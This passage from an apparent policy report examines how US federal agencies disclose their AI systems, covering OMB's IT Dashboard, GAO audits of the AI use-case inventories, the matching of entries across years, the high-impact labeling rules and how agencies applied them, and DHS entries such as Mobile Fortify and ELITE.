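AB 2013's enforcement is also weak. The law assigns enforcement to no agency, and the general consumer law that would probably apply allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU has a standard template and fines that can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The template makes missing answers easier to spot, but in both places it is much harder to check whether an answer is true, because outsiders with access only to the model usually can't determine what is in its training data.

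Supporters of these laws often compare them to nutrition labels, but Shen and colleagues point out that US labels have the same problem. In a 1994 random sample, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Agriculture Department later stopped doing random checks. Shen and colleagues accept Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that consumers rarely read disclosures, but not their conclusion that mandates should be abandoned. They would direct AI disclosures at journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can read them on the public's behalf.

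### The federal IT Dashboard

Federal agencies have published judgments about their own technology under OMB's supervision for 17 years. In 2009, OMB launched the IT Dashboard, a public website that shows the cost and schedule of hundreds of major IT projects at 26 agencies. Each project also has a risk rating from the agency's chief information officer (CIO), which is supposed to reflect how likely the project is to meet its goals.

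At first, officials used the federal IT Dashboard. In January 2010, the federal CIO began selecting projects for "TechStat" sessions, where OMB and agency leaders reviewed them face to face. GAO's *Information Technology*, testimony from April 2011, reports that a June 2010 session halted development funding for a National Archives project until the agency had a strategic plan. This is close to accountability in Bovens's sense, since the agency had to explain itself to officials who could stop its funding. GAO's *Information Technology* (2013) reports that OMB had held 79 sessions on 55 projects by April 2013.

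It is unclear how much the sessions achieved. OMB claimed savings of $4 billion across the government. GAO looked at four agencies and could verify about $22 million, according to Nextgov's *We Should Be Getting More From IT Project Reviews, Report Says* (2013). The two figures cover different sets of agencies, so the gap doesn't show that the other savings weren't real, but GAO also found that OMB had not done enough to check agencies' reported savings.

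In 2014, Congress wrote the public list of projects into law. GAO has since compared samples of the ratings with its own reading of each project's risk documents, in GAO's *IT Dashboard* (2016) and again in GAO's *IT Dashboard* audit of October 2026:

| | 2016 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Projects compared | 95 | 53 |
| CIO's rating matched GAO's | 22 (23%) | 27 (51%) |
| GAO saw more risk than the CIO | 60 (63%) | 24 (45%) |
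| GAO saw less risk than the CIO | 13 (14%) | 2 (4%) |
| Ratings not updated on time | 40 (42%) | 21 (40%) |

The ratings seem to have become more accurate, although GAO selected projects differently each time and the deadlines for updates had changed. Almost all the remaining errors favor the agency. GAO attributes them to late updates and slow rating processes and does not accuse anyone of deliberately inflating the ratings. Late updates could explain some of this pattern, because a troubled project usually gets worse before anyone revises its rating. But a CIO also has little to gain from giving a bad rating that invites a review.

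The update rule shows how a disclosure duty can weaken without anyone breaking it. In 2016, OMB's guidance called for monthly rating updates, and GAO recommended that four agencies meet that standard. The Defense Department refused. OMB then dropped the fixed schedule and said only that it expected new ratings at certain points in the budget process. GAO checked Defense's 26 major projects against the looser standard and found that 21 had new ratings in at least two months of the year, while three had none. It closed the recommendation as implemented.

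Meanwhile, the reviews that had given the ratings some force declined. GAO's *IT Portfolio Management* (2024) found that OMB and agencies were not fully carrying out the legally required reviews of IT portfolios and high-risk projects. MeriTalk's *Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments* reports that OMB had stopped its own portfolio reviews, citing a lack of resources.

In April 2026, OMB announced that it would replace the Dashboard with a simpler system, without giving a date. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal CIO, called the Dashboard a "costly, inefficient process" (Bracken, 2026, *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*). Agencies now have to supply only the data that statutes require, though the existing data is still public. When GAO made 17 new recommendations to nine agencies that October, five agencies agreed with all of theirs, Commerce and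 Defense disagreed, and Treasury took no position. Homeland Security agreed to report on time but not to ensure that its ratings reflect a project's ability to meet its goals.

The Dashboard had better content than most AI inventory entries because readers could compare its ratings. It led to consequences when a senior official chose to act on the ratings, and these seem to have faded as the reviews did.

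### How to recognize boilerplate

A paragraph probably contains little information if another organization could publish it with only the names changed. This is true of many general risk factors and much of what Google and OpenAI publish about training data. Identical text from different publishers is a related warning sign. The 18 audit reports in New York included only 13 different ones, because some employers had posted the same document as their software vendor. Agencies that buy the same product may honestly describe it in the same words, but repetition is more worrying in a field about test results or effects on people, which should differ from one place to another.

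An assessor should also ask what would make the statement false. A company that writes that its data "may include" personal information can't be wrong, but someone with access to the records could check a claim that the vendor tested the system in March and it missed 12% of cases.

Some warning signs appear only when all the entries are read together. If almost every result is favorable, as with the hiring audits, either the systems are unusually good or the bad results are missing. If a project has changed a great deal since its entry was last updated, probably nobody is maintaining the entry.

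An assessor should consider blank fields separately and find out whether they mean "none", "not applicable", "unknown" or "we did not answer". The assessor should also find out whether an organization that decides it is exempt has to record its reasons. Without that record, an assessor, like the Cornell students, can't tell a lawful gap from a violation.

An entry can pass all of these checks and still be inaccurate. The Dashboard ratings were specific and comparable, but GAO read the agencies' own risk documents and found that the ratings were often too optimistic.

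## Checking whether an inventory is complete

An inventory's coverage is the number of AI systems an agency has listed divided by the number it should have listed. Nobody outside the agency knows the second number, and often nobody inside does either.

An outsider can get around this by listing AI systems from another source, such as contracts or privacy notices, and counting how many also appear in the inventory. If a search of contracts turns up 100 AI systems and the inventory includes 60 of them, coverage is about 60%. If the inventory has 600 entries, the agency probably has around 1,000 systems. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way: they mark some, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

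This arithmetic works only if systems on one list are no more likely than other systems to be on the other. That is doubtful for government AI, because a careful office will tend to have a contract on file, a privacy assessment and an inventory entry for the same system, while a careless office may have none of the three. The comparison then misses the careless office's systems, which makes the inventory look more complete than it is.

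Two cheaper checks don't need a second list: whether the agency published anything, and whether it filled in the required fields.

### Whether the agency published anything

For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked in late 2022 which agencies had posted the inventories due that March under the 2020 executive order. They started with an official directory of 278 federal bodies and removed the Defense Department's agencies, the intelligence agencies and 19 independent regulators, all of which the order exempted, leaving 220. For each one, they tried the web address where the inventory was supposed to be, searched the web and the agency's own site, and looked in the library at AI.gov.

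Lawrence and colleagues found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies (76%), either under the agency's own name or in its parent department's list. This figure is hard to interpret because neither the order nor the guidance specified whether an agency with no AI had to publish an empty list. They therefore repeated the count for agencies with more than 400 employees, and then for agencies where the 2020 census of federal AI had already found at least one use.

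| Agencies with no published inventory, November 2022 | Counting sub-agencies separately | Counting parent agencies only |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| AI use already known in 2020 | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the most useful, because these agencies couldn't easily claim that they had nothing to list. (In the paper's text, the last figure is reversed, with 11 agencies that had published and 12 that had not, but it is about half either way.) Some may have dropped the system since the census, but others had probably started using AI, and the census defined AI more narrowly than the order did.

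A published inventory could also be empty. The Department of Housing and Urban Development posted a statement that it had no relevant AI uses, although the census had found at least one. Lawrence and colleagues counted this as publishing in the first two rows and as a failure to publish in the third.

Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, and eight agencies, including Housing, Treasury and Transportation, later posted an inventory or an explanation. Some might have done so anyway. Seven of the eight belonged to the group of large agencies over whose finances OMB has extra authority. The researchers took this as a sign that pressure from the White House matters.

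This check has become less informative as more agencies publish. It can still detect delays. According to FedScoop, agencies were supposed to post their 2025 lists by December 2, but the deadline for sending them to OMB fell during a government shutdown, and OMB made allowances. The check can't show whether an agency made a serious effort to find its systems. OMB's 2024 memorandum required agencies to write compliance plans, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that nearly half of the plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive.

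### Whether the agency filled in the required fields

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) examined the fiscal 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 uses in total, and three had reported none. The auditors compared the entries with the official instructions and interviewed agency staff. Five of the 20 agencies had given comprehensive information about each use. The other 15 had left gaps or made errors, such as omitting how far along a system was or whether the agency could release the entry to the public. Two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

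The five inventories with every field filled in may still have left out AI systems, because the comparison covered only the uses that agencies had reported. An agency with 50 systems could have listed two, filled in every field, and counted among the five. Missing fields can also make coverage harder to check. Without the stage of each system, a reader can't tell planned systems from those in operation, and so can't compare the list with any outside record of what the agency is running.

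Of the 35 recommendations GAO made to 19 agencies, 15 were for an agency to bring its inventory into line with the instructions. By August 2024, the date of the latest progress note on GAO's website, GAO had closed four of the 35: one to OMB, two to the government's personnel office, and one to the Transportation Department about its plans for regulating AI. All 15 about inventories were still open.

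Agencies had not yet filed their 2024 inventories at that point, and some may have fixed their lists since. Homeland Security and VA sent GAO their 2023 inventories as evidence of improvement, but GAO found that both still had gaps. Transportation sent a list compiled under an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy.

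### Comparing the inventory with another record

Privacy documents make a good second list to check an inventory against because federal law requires a privacy assessment for new information systems that handle identifiable personal data. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of Homeland Security, uses a face-matching system called the Traveler Verification Service to check people entering and leaving the country. Lawrence and colleagues found that CBP had published six privacy impact assessments on its entry and exit operations, 13 shorter privacy analyses, and a public website about the technology. The system was missing from Homeland Security's inventory, although the inventory included other AI uses that CBP had disclosed.

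They found a similar mismatch at the Energy Department. Its inventory contained 45 uses from three offices. The department's fossil fuel office was not one of them, though it had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those may have been research that the department did not have to list.

Homeland Security's inventory has since grown from 67 uses in total in 2023 to 158 active uses in 2024. Part of that increase probably comes from older systems that the department had failed to list before. By 2025, the inventory also included CBP's use of face matching at airline check-in. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* compared the 2024 edition with the department's privacy documents and judged that it often added to them and cleared up earlier inconsistencies.

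An inventory could also be checked against federal contracts. For the 2024 inventory, OMB asked agencies for the identification number of each contract behind a system. With that number, a reader could find the contract in federal spending records. The reader could also search those records for AI contracts that have no entry in the inventory. In FedScoop's *Policy experts see missing pieces in agencies' AI use case disclosures*, researchers had asked for contract numbers to allow this kind of check. For 2025, as Das and colleagues note, OMB replaced the number with the vendor's name. A large vendor may hold many contracts with one department, so the name often won't identify the right one.

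Researchers can also combine sources. Fu (2023), a student research poster at the University of Pennsylvania, counted 753 AI uses at 87 of 239 federal agencies. Of these, 182 were in agencies' own inventories but missing from the government's central collection at AI.gov. Further searches found another 161 uses, though some may have belonged to bodies that were not required to produce an inventory. A student project is less thoroughly checked than GAO's work, but the count shows how much an outsider can add without special access.

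All of these records depend on what agencies acknowledge or buy. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) instead looks for signs of AI-written text in governments' own public documents. This method could reveal an office whose staff use a chatbot every day but don't report it. It can't detect a risk score or a face-matching system, because neither produces prose.

### The released immigration records

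An agency's own internal list is a better check on its public inventory than anything an outsider can assemble. Three advocacy organizations, Just Futures Law, Pangea Legal Services and Mijente, obtained such records from Homeland Security by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that, according to these records, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had roughly 42 AI tools in internal use in May 2024. The department's public inventory listed 23 at the time.

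Since 23 is about 55% of 42, the public list covered at most about 55% of ICE's AI tools. The figure is a maximum because ICE's internal list may have been incomplete. But it assumes that every public entry matches one tool on the internal list and that ICE had to publish all 42. The table shows how the result would change if these assumptions were wrong. The numbers in the last three rows are invented for illustration.

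| Assumption | Calculation | Share of tools listed |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 public entries match a tool on the internal list, and ICE had to list all 42 | 23 ÷ 42 | 55% |
| Eight public entries describe tools missing from the internal list | 23 ÷ 50 | 46% |
| The law let ICE leave out ten of the 19 unlisted tools | 23 ÷ 32 | 72% |
| ICE adopted five of the unlisted tools after the department had compiled its public list | 23 ÷ 37 | 62% |

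The count also treats each inventory entry as one tool. If a few public entries each covered two tools, the public list would include more of the 42 than it seems to. The 55% figure is a reasonable ceiling on how much of ICE's AI the public could see in May 2024, but it doesn't measure ICE's compliance with the rules, because an agency that followed every exemption correctly could also score 55%.

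The same set of records showed about 75 AI systems at CBP, 62 of them active. CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses, and Mackler describes the two figures as having converged. This is weaker evidence of good coverage than it appears, because the internal records are from about 2024 and the page is from 2026. CBP has presumably retired some systems and adopted others since, so the two lists could be similar in length and still differ in many of their items. Comparing the lists by name would settle the question for both agencies, if the names are similar enough to match.

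### Matching systems across several records

*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, 2026) attempted that kind of matching on a large scale. According to Das and colleagues, it compared the AI inventory with two other kinds of public federal records. Its co-authors include Sorelle Friedler, the former Biden administration adviser who criticized VA's 2025 entries.

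The Privacy Act of 1974 requires system-of-records notices. In these notices, as IAPP's *A view from DC* explains, agencies set out their legal authority to collect, process and keep personal information. An agency must also send OMB an information collection request when it wants to gather information from the public, for example through a new form. A system that scores applicants for a benefit might appear in the inventory, in a notice about the applicants' files, and in a request for the application form. If it appears in the notice and the request but not in the inventory, someone can ask the agency why.

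Lurie and colleagues also matched inventory entries from 2024 with entries from 2025, and ran into the same difficulties in both exercises. Systems have no identification number that stays the same from one record to the next. Agencies also describe their systems at different scales. One privacy notice might cover a database that feeds several AI tools, while two bureaus of the Justice Department each have their own entry for the same commercial product, Thomson Reuters CLEAR. And since agencies update the inventory once a year, a system can run for many months before it is due to appear.

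Das and colleagues faced these problems when they linked the federal files, and their results show roughly how large the problems are. They first matched entries with identical titles or identification numbers. For the rest, they scored the similarity of titles and descriptions, used an algorithm to propose the best pairs, and had one researcher accept or reject the likely ones. Some matches remained uncertain, such as the one between the "NIH Grants Virtual Assistant" of 2023 and the "NBS Virtual Assistant" of 2024.

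Only 254 of the 710 entries from 2023 (36%) could be linked to an entry in the 2024 file, and 1,332 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 (62%) could be linked to one in the 2025 file. The remaining 801 entries from 2024 may describe systems that agencies dropped, renamed, merged, split up, or stopped reporting while still using them. An outsider comparing one year's inventory with the next can't tell which of these happened. The 2025 file has a column for identification numbers, but it is blank for 704 entries.

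In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries and found that different sources on the same jurisdiction overlapped only in part. Poor overlap may mean that each source is missing a lot, or that the compilers were counting different things. In the second case, the fish-in-a-lake calculation would overestimate the total.

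### Why systems go unlisted

An assessor who finds a gap should work out its cause before judging the agency. A gap can come from honest disagreement, poor administration, a lawful exemption, or a failure to report something the agency plainly should have.

Disagreement about the definition of AI is the most basic cause. The broad definition used in the 2020 order covers an "artificial system" that learns from data or is designed to approximate a cognitive task. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) states that no system is too simple to count as AI. Staff still disagree when they apply this language to particular software. A New York City task force on automated decisions broke apart largely because its members could not agree on what they were supposed to examine.

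It can be just as unclear which office should report a system. The US Geological Survey accounted for 55 of the 65 uses in the Interior Department's 2022 inventory. Some of those appeared to be joint projects with other Interior agencies that had listed nothing.

Poor administration probably explains many other gaps. Each Energy Department office that reported AI uses in 2022 had named one contact for all its uses, and Lawrence and colleagues suspected that the offices that reported none had never appointed anyone. FedScoop reported that GAO has also told the Small Business Administration, which left a pilot off its list, to specify who is responsible for reporting AI uses.

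New York State has had the same trouble. According to Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), the state comptroller found in April 2025 that agencies were poorly equipped to identify AI because training was "non-existent". The comptroller predicted that the coming inventory would miss some uses, and reporters later found that the inventory lacked some high-profile programs. A spokesman for the state's technology office pointed to new training but did not say which agencies had to take part.

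Lawful withholding is harder for outsiders to assess, especially in law enforcement. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel that advised the president on AI, examined this problem in *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the Sensitive Law Enforcement* (2024). The Justice Department's 2022 inventory took up one page and listed one FBI use, a system for analyzing crime tips. The committee recommended narrowing the exception for sensitive law enforcement uses. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* reports that the department's 2025 inventory lists 50 FBI uses, more than twice as many as the year before.

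Nobody outside the FBI can easily tell how many of the 50 it was already using in 2022. If it was using many of them, it may have applied the exception to them then or not reported them. Mackler objects that the Department of Homeland Security decides for itself which of its systems are too sensitive to disclose. Agencies can also lawfully exclude research, and that exclusion accounts for most of the jump in NASA's total.

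OMB itself created a large gap in 2025 when it changed how agencies report commercial off-the-shelf AI, such as purchased office assistants. In 2024, agencies had to indicate whether each entry was one of 19 common tasks, such as summarizing a long report. For 2025, each agency instead filled in one form for the whole agency, answering yes or no for each of 20 tasks. Das and colleagues found forms from 45 agencies, so the public record of the government's everyday use of commercial AI is at most 900 yes-or-no answers, plus product names.

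The form has made agencies' use of commercial AI more visible. About 87% of agencies reported using it to summarize long reports in 2025, up from 39% in 2024, although some of the increase probably comes from how easy it is to tick a box once for the whole agency. But the form doesn't record what data goes into the product or who checks the output. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, appears on the forms of 37 agencies. The same "yes" could cover a manager who has it summarize meeting papers and a caseworker who has it summarize disability files. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an agency's reliance on a common product like ChatGPT could be quite important, depending on what staff do with it.

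Once an assessor has ruled out these explanations, the agency has simply omitted an AI system that no exemption covers. The Traveler Verification Service is the closest thing to a clear public example. CBP had described the system at length elsewhere, so concealment is an unlikely motive, and the omission could have been a clerical failure. An outsider can often establish that a system is missing, but finding out why usually takes the agency's internal records. This is the case for the roughly 19 ICE tools that were not on the public list in 2024. Just Futures Law is now suing for more records on ICE's AI, including the ImmigrationOS platform, which combines government and commercial data to help choose whom to target for enforcement.

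## Checking whether the entries say anything

An inventory entry can contain almost no information about the system it lists. The most thorough evidence comes from the November 2026 study by Das and colleagues, who followed entries through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 files. To count missing answers, they first had to work out which questions each entry had to answer, which depends mostly on the label the agency gives its own system.

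### How the label decides the questions

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something on OMB's list. The list covers civil rights and privacy; access to things like housing, credit and jobs; critical government services; health and safety; infrastructure; and strategic assets. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) reproduces it.

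OMB presumes that some kinds of use are high-impact, such as biometric identification and screening applicants for federal jobs. If an agency decides that a particular use doesn't meet the definition, one of its officials must send written documentation to the agency's chief AI officer, and the public entry must include a reason.

| Label in the 2025 inventory | Must the entry give a reason for the label? | Must it answer the nine governance questions? |
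|---|---|---|
| High-impact, already deployed | No | Yes |
| High-impact, not yet deployed | No | No |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | Yes | No |
| Not high-impact | No | No |

The nine questions cover testing before deployment, an impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals, and consultation with users and the public. An outsider questioning an agency about a risky system would most want the answers to these questions, but an entry with a lower label includes none of them.

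VA, for example, had deployed the GE Logiq E10, an ultrasound machine, and labeled it not high-impact. It therefore had to state whether the system used personally identifiable information, but it left that question blank. It did not have to state whether it had assessed the system's impact, so a blank there would be allowed. The two kinds of blank look the same in the file.

The label also matters outside the inventory. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to stop using a high-impact system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. An agency that can't meet a particular requirement may ask its chief AI officer to waive it, but OPM's model wording for such a request commits the agency to reassessing the waiver at least once a year. A lower label removes all the high-impact requirements at once. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reviewed about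 20 agency compliance plans that fall and found none that reported an approved waiver. The deadline for meeting the requirements was still months away, so agencies may not have needed waivers yet.

### What happened to the labels between 2024 and 2025

In 2024, agencies labeled each use as affecting rights, safety, both or neither. In 2025, OMB merged the rights and safety labels into a single high-impact category, defined by the same kinds of effects. Das and colleagues could therefore check whether a system kept an equivalent label from one year to the next.

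Of the 1,332 uses matched between the two files, 1,162 had titles that were identical or began the same way. The matching favors systems that kept their names, and the results may not hold for the 801 unmatched entries from 2024.

Better records would have made entries easier to match. Homeland Security's 2024 inventory gave each use an ID number that stays the same even if the name changes (DHS, 2025). But even with stable IDs, entries can't be matched one to one when agencies merge them. Homeland Security, for example, combined two cybersecurity uses, numbers 103 and 105, under a new number, 2403 (DHS, 2024).

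The matched uses moved as follows:

| Label in 2024 | Uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Not high-impact | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects rights | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Affects safety | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Affects both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Affects neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |

The remaining 15 uses had no usable label in 2024. Of the 272 labeled that year as affecting rights, safety or both, 228 stayed in the top category and 44, about one in six, left it. Agencies gave 16 of the 44 the label that requires a written reason. They labeled the other 28 "not high-impact", which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them, including all of VA's. Half of the 28 had been labeled in 2024 as affecting both rights and safety.

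Some of these changes may be correct. An agency could have been too cautious in 2024, or could have started using a system differently. But 18 entries give readers no way to find out, and the rules allow this. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights advocacy group, told FedScoop that every downgrade should at least have a written justification. He was commenting on changes that Homeland Security made in July 2026.

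Agencies also moved uses in the other direction. They raised 13 from "neither" to high-impact and moved 44 from "neither" to "presumed high-impact but determined not", so they now had to give a public reason for a judgment they had previously made without one. Those 44 were among the 61 matched uses with that label in 2025, so the label usually added an explanation rather than marking a downgrade.

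The 86 uses with no label are harder to defend, because without one nobody can tell which questions the agency had to answer. According to Das and colleagues, Quinn Anex-Ries's 2025 and 2026 reviews of the inventories for CDT also found blank and inconsistent risk labels. When CDT (2026) announced the second review, it described the first year of the new rules as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". It blamed the gaps on scarcer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure at agencies that were adopting AI quickly.

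### The reasons agencies gave

In the 2025 file, 110 entries have the label "presumed high-impact but determined not", and all but one give a reason. Those 109 entries give only 69 different reasons.

The Justice Department used one sentence for all 32 of its entries, essentially OMB's definition with "not" added and a small error in the memorandum's number. One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial product. In 2024, Justice labeled it as affecting rights but left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025, Justice described the system's outputs in exactly the same words but changed the label, so the department no longer had to answer the question.

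Other agencies wrote more specific reasons, though these have problems of their own:

- Homeland Security wrote that the results of one system "can only be utilized for investigative leads". This limits what officers may do with a match, but doesn't explain how they weigh one.
- Customs and Border Protection wrote that its face matching at airline check-in is "an option for travelers, not a requirement". That is useful to know, though the entry would be better if it also covered what happens to a traveler whom the system fails to match.
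- The Energy Department wrote for several systems that it had not yet determined the impact. This may well be honest for a system still in development, but it contradicts a label that means the department has made a determination.

Agencies also labeled the same or similar systems differently. PATTERN, which scores how likely a federal prisoner is to reoffend, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs labeled it high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons did not. VA gave different labels to two related ultrasound products, the Vivid iq and the Vivid E80/E90/E95, although it reported the same output for both and had put both in the top category in 2024.

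Part of the explanation may be that agencies reach their labels in different ways. According to FedScoop's review of the compliance plans, Energy uses a checklist, Labor uses an assessment form, and Transportation has a committee that advises the chief AI officer. Differences between agencies don't explain PATTERN, though, because both offices belong to the Justice Department.

### What the high-impact entries contain

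The 227 deployed high-impact entries in the 2025 file should be the most informative, since agencies must answer all nine governance questions for them. Das and colleagues found that the question about potential impacts was blank in 102 of them (44.9%).

This figure reflects VA more than the government as a whole, because VA accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks. VA filled in the answers for most of its uses after the April 2026 compliance deadline and moved the rest to labels that don't require them. The gap in the combined file was therefore partly due to timing, which the file doesn't show.

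The answers that agencies did give often contained little information. Homeland Security was already using its AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool, but it wrote in the tool's entry that it would identify potential impacts during an impact assessment. For many of its systems, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the responsible official had relied on the department's AI governance practices, but it did not say what it had found through those practices.

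The entry for Homeland Security's Passenger Security Assessment Model is better. It lists specific risks, including that the model can miss threats, can flag innocent people, and could disproportionately target certain types of travelers because of bias. A reader can ask the department about each one. The entry does not cover who reviews a flagged traveler or how anyone would notice a missed threat.

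Of the deployed high-impact entries, 18.1% (41) reported established training for the people who operate the system. Most of these were from Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration. Every Justice entry reported that training was in progress, and every VA entry left the question blank. Excluding the 94 VA entries that also listed no potential impacts raises the share to at least 31%. That is still low for systems that affect people's rights or safety, and no entry described what the operators had learned about interpreting or overriding the AI.

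Most agencies said much more about why they wanted the systems. Das and colleagues ran a keyword search on 2,821 answers about expected benefits. About 45% mentioned some form of efficiency, such as saving time or money, and 13 (0.5%) mentioned equity or fairness. The method is crude, but better keywords would not reverse a difference this large.

### What improved, and what the form stopped asking

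The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The drop after 2024 is smaller than it looks, because 11 of the 62 fields were only boxes for explaining an answer to another question. OMB also added questions in 2025, including those on operator training, fail-safes and the written reason for a label.

Some of the removed questions were important, however. In 2024, agencies had to report whether a high-stakes system could take a significant action without direct human involvement, what they had done to find and reduce differences in its performance between demographic groups, how they told people that AI was involved, and whether people could opt out. The 2025 form has no equivalent of these four questions. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), OMB's 2025 memorandum still requires impact assessments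 that cover data about protected groups, but it doesn't repeat the explicit 2024 requirement to check for differences in performance.

Agencies answered the remaining questions more often. In 2025, 99.3% of entries named the type of AI involved, up from 44.4% in 2023, when agencies described it in their own words. OMB didn't ask in 2024. Among entries that had to state who built the system, the share that didn't fell from about one in five in 2024 to under 3% in 2025.

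A fixed list of options probably produced much of this improvement, but it also made the entries less detailed. In 2023, an agency might have written that it used a convolutional neural network, a particular design for analyzing images. In 2025 it would have picked "computer vision", which gives an expert less help in guessing how the system might fail. Fixed options are easier to count, though, and they allowed Das and colleagues to report that generative AI made up more than half of the entries on IT and on human resources.

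Answers about demographic data show more clearly that fewer blanks don't always mean more information. Among entries where agencies had to state which demographic variables their model used, the share left blank fell from 57.6% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, but the number that listed any variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Some agencies instead gave a general assurance that they used demographic variables in compliance with the law.

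Das and colleagues then looked at matched uses that had to answer the same question in both years, so that a change in the rules could not explain a missing answer:

| Question | Uses that had to answer in both years | Blank in 2024, answered in 2025 | Answered in 2024, blank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140, of which Justice 105 | 46, of which VA 34 |
| Does it involve personally identifiable information? | 485 | 102, of which Justice 100 | 90, of which VA 76 |
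| Does it have a security approval? | 548 | 110, of which Justice 105 | 89, of which VA 84 |

Justice and VA produced nearly all of these changes. In the other agencies, about 42 answers appeared and 31 disappeared. Justice probably began filling in the form and VA probably stopped, so a government-wide average would be a poor guide to any particular agency. The Interior Department answered in both years but switched 52 uses from having a security approval to not having one. It may have changed its procedures, or may only have read the question differently, since an approval can belong to a larger system that contains the AI.

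The comparison is much weaker for the governance questions. Agencies had to report on an impact assessment in both years for only 26 uses. They answered both times for 17 of these, and for the other nine they answered in 2024 but left the question blank in 2025.

### Following one system from year to year

VA probably wasn't trying to hide something about the Care Assessment Needs Score when it left blanks in the score's 2025 entry. That year, the department left the question about personal information blank for all 159 uses that required an answer, after answering it for nearly all of its uses a year earlier. Neither file indicates that the score itself had changed.

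An answer can also change without becoming a blank. ICE used the Hurricane Score to help decide how closely to supervise people with open immigration cases. Homeland Security acknowledged in the entry that an inaccurate score could lead to stricter or more lenient requirements for a person. Das and colleagues compared its entries:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error named | False positives and bias | False positives |
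| Demographic variables | Included country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed |
| Can people contest the outcome? | Yes, through an established fallback and escalation process | No, the law precludes an appeal |

The 2025 entry also describes the score as one of many factors in managing a case. The department did not explain any of the revisions.

Removing country of origin from a model would be a substantial change that matters to anyone worried about discrimination. But OMB also changed the answer options for this question in 2025 and removed the box for variables that were not on the list. If Homeland Security had typed "country of origin" into that box, the variable could have disappeared from the entry while remaining in the model. The question on contesting an outcome also changed, from asking about a fallback and escalation process in 2024 to asking about an appeal in 2025.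 ICE staff might have had a way to escalate a disputed score even if the person being scored had no legal right to appeal.

The department could settle each point in one sentence. But an outsider would know to ask only if they had kept the old file, because the 2025 entry contains no trace of the earlier answers. Homeland Security retired the score in July 2026.

Small changes in wording can lose information too. In 2024, VA compared Nediser, which drafts radiology reports, to a radiology resident whose drafts the attending radiologist reviews, so a patient could tell who checks the work. In 2025, VA wrote that the system "always requires human in the loop", a phrase that doesn't identify the person or what they do.

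### A complete inventory at Homeland Security

After its 2023 audit, GAO still found gaps in Homeland Security's next inventory. EconoTimes reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in the inventory the department published that January.

This is a narrow improvement. GAO's finding didn't establish whether the systems work or how they affect people. It also covered only the published inventory, and an earlier inspector general audit had found 66 AI uses that the department kept off the public list without formal justification.

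In *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) judged the inventory much more harshly. They argued that Homeland Security and ICE failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards, and that the public can't assess the risks of particular systems from the entries.

The entry for Mobile Fortify shows how an inventory can satisfy an auditor checking for required answers and still frustrate a reader. ICE officers use this app to identify people from their faces, fingerprints and identity documents. The department labels it high-impact, so it must answer all nine governance questions. Asked about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results or error rate. ICE also states that it does not own,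 train, test or evaluate the matching models, which belong to Customs and Border Protection. This is one of the entry's more useful statements because it shows readers which agency to ask about accuracy.

The required information also depends on how a use is labeled. Tech Policy Press counted 238 uses in the department's inventory, of which 55 were high-impact and 49 were presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The department could complete all 49 of those entries without answering any of the nine governance questions. An auditor checking whether an inventory is informative therefore has to examine the labels as well as the fields.

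### When a person makes the final decision

One of the 49 is ELITE, a tool built on Palantir technology. It uses generative AI to pull addresses out of records such as rap sheets and warrants, and immigration officers use the addresses to find people. Homeland Security argues that the AI's output isn't a principal basis for any action because officers review and validate each lead before deciding what to do.

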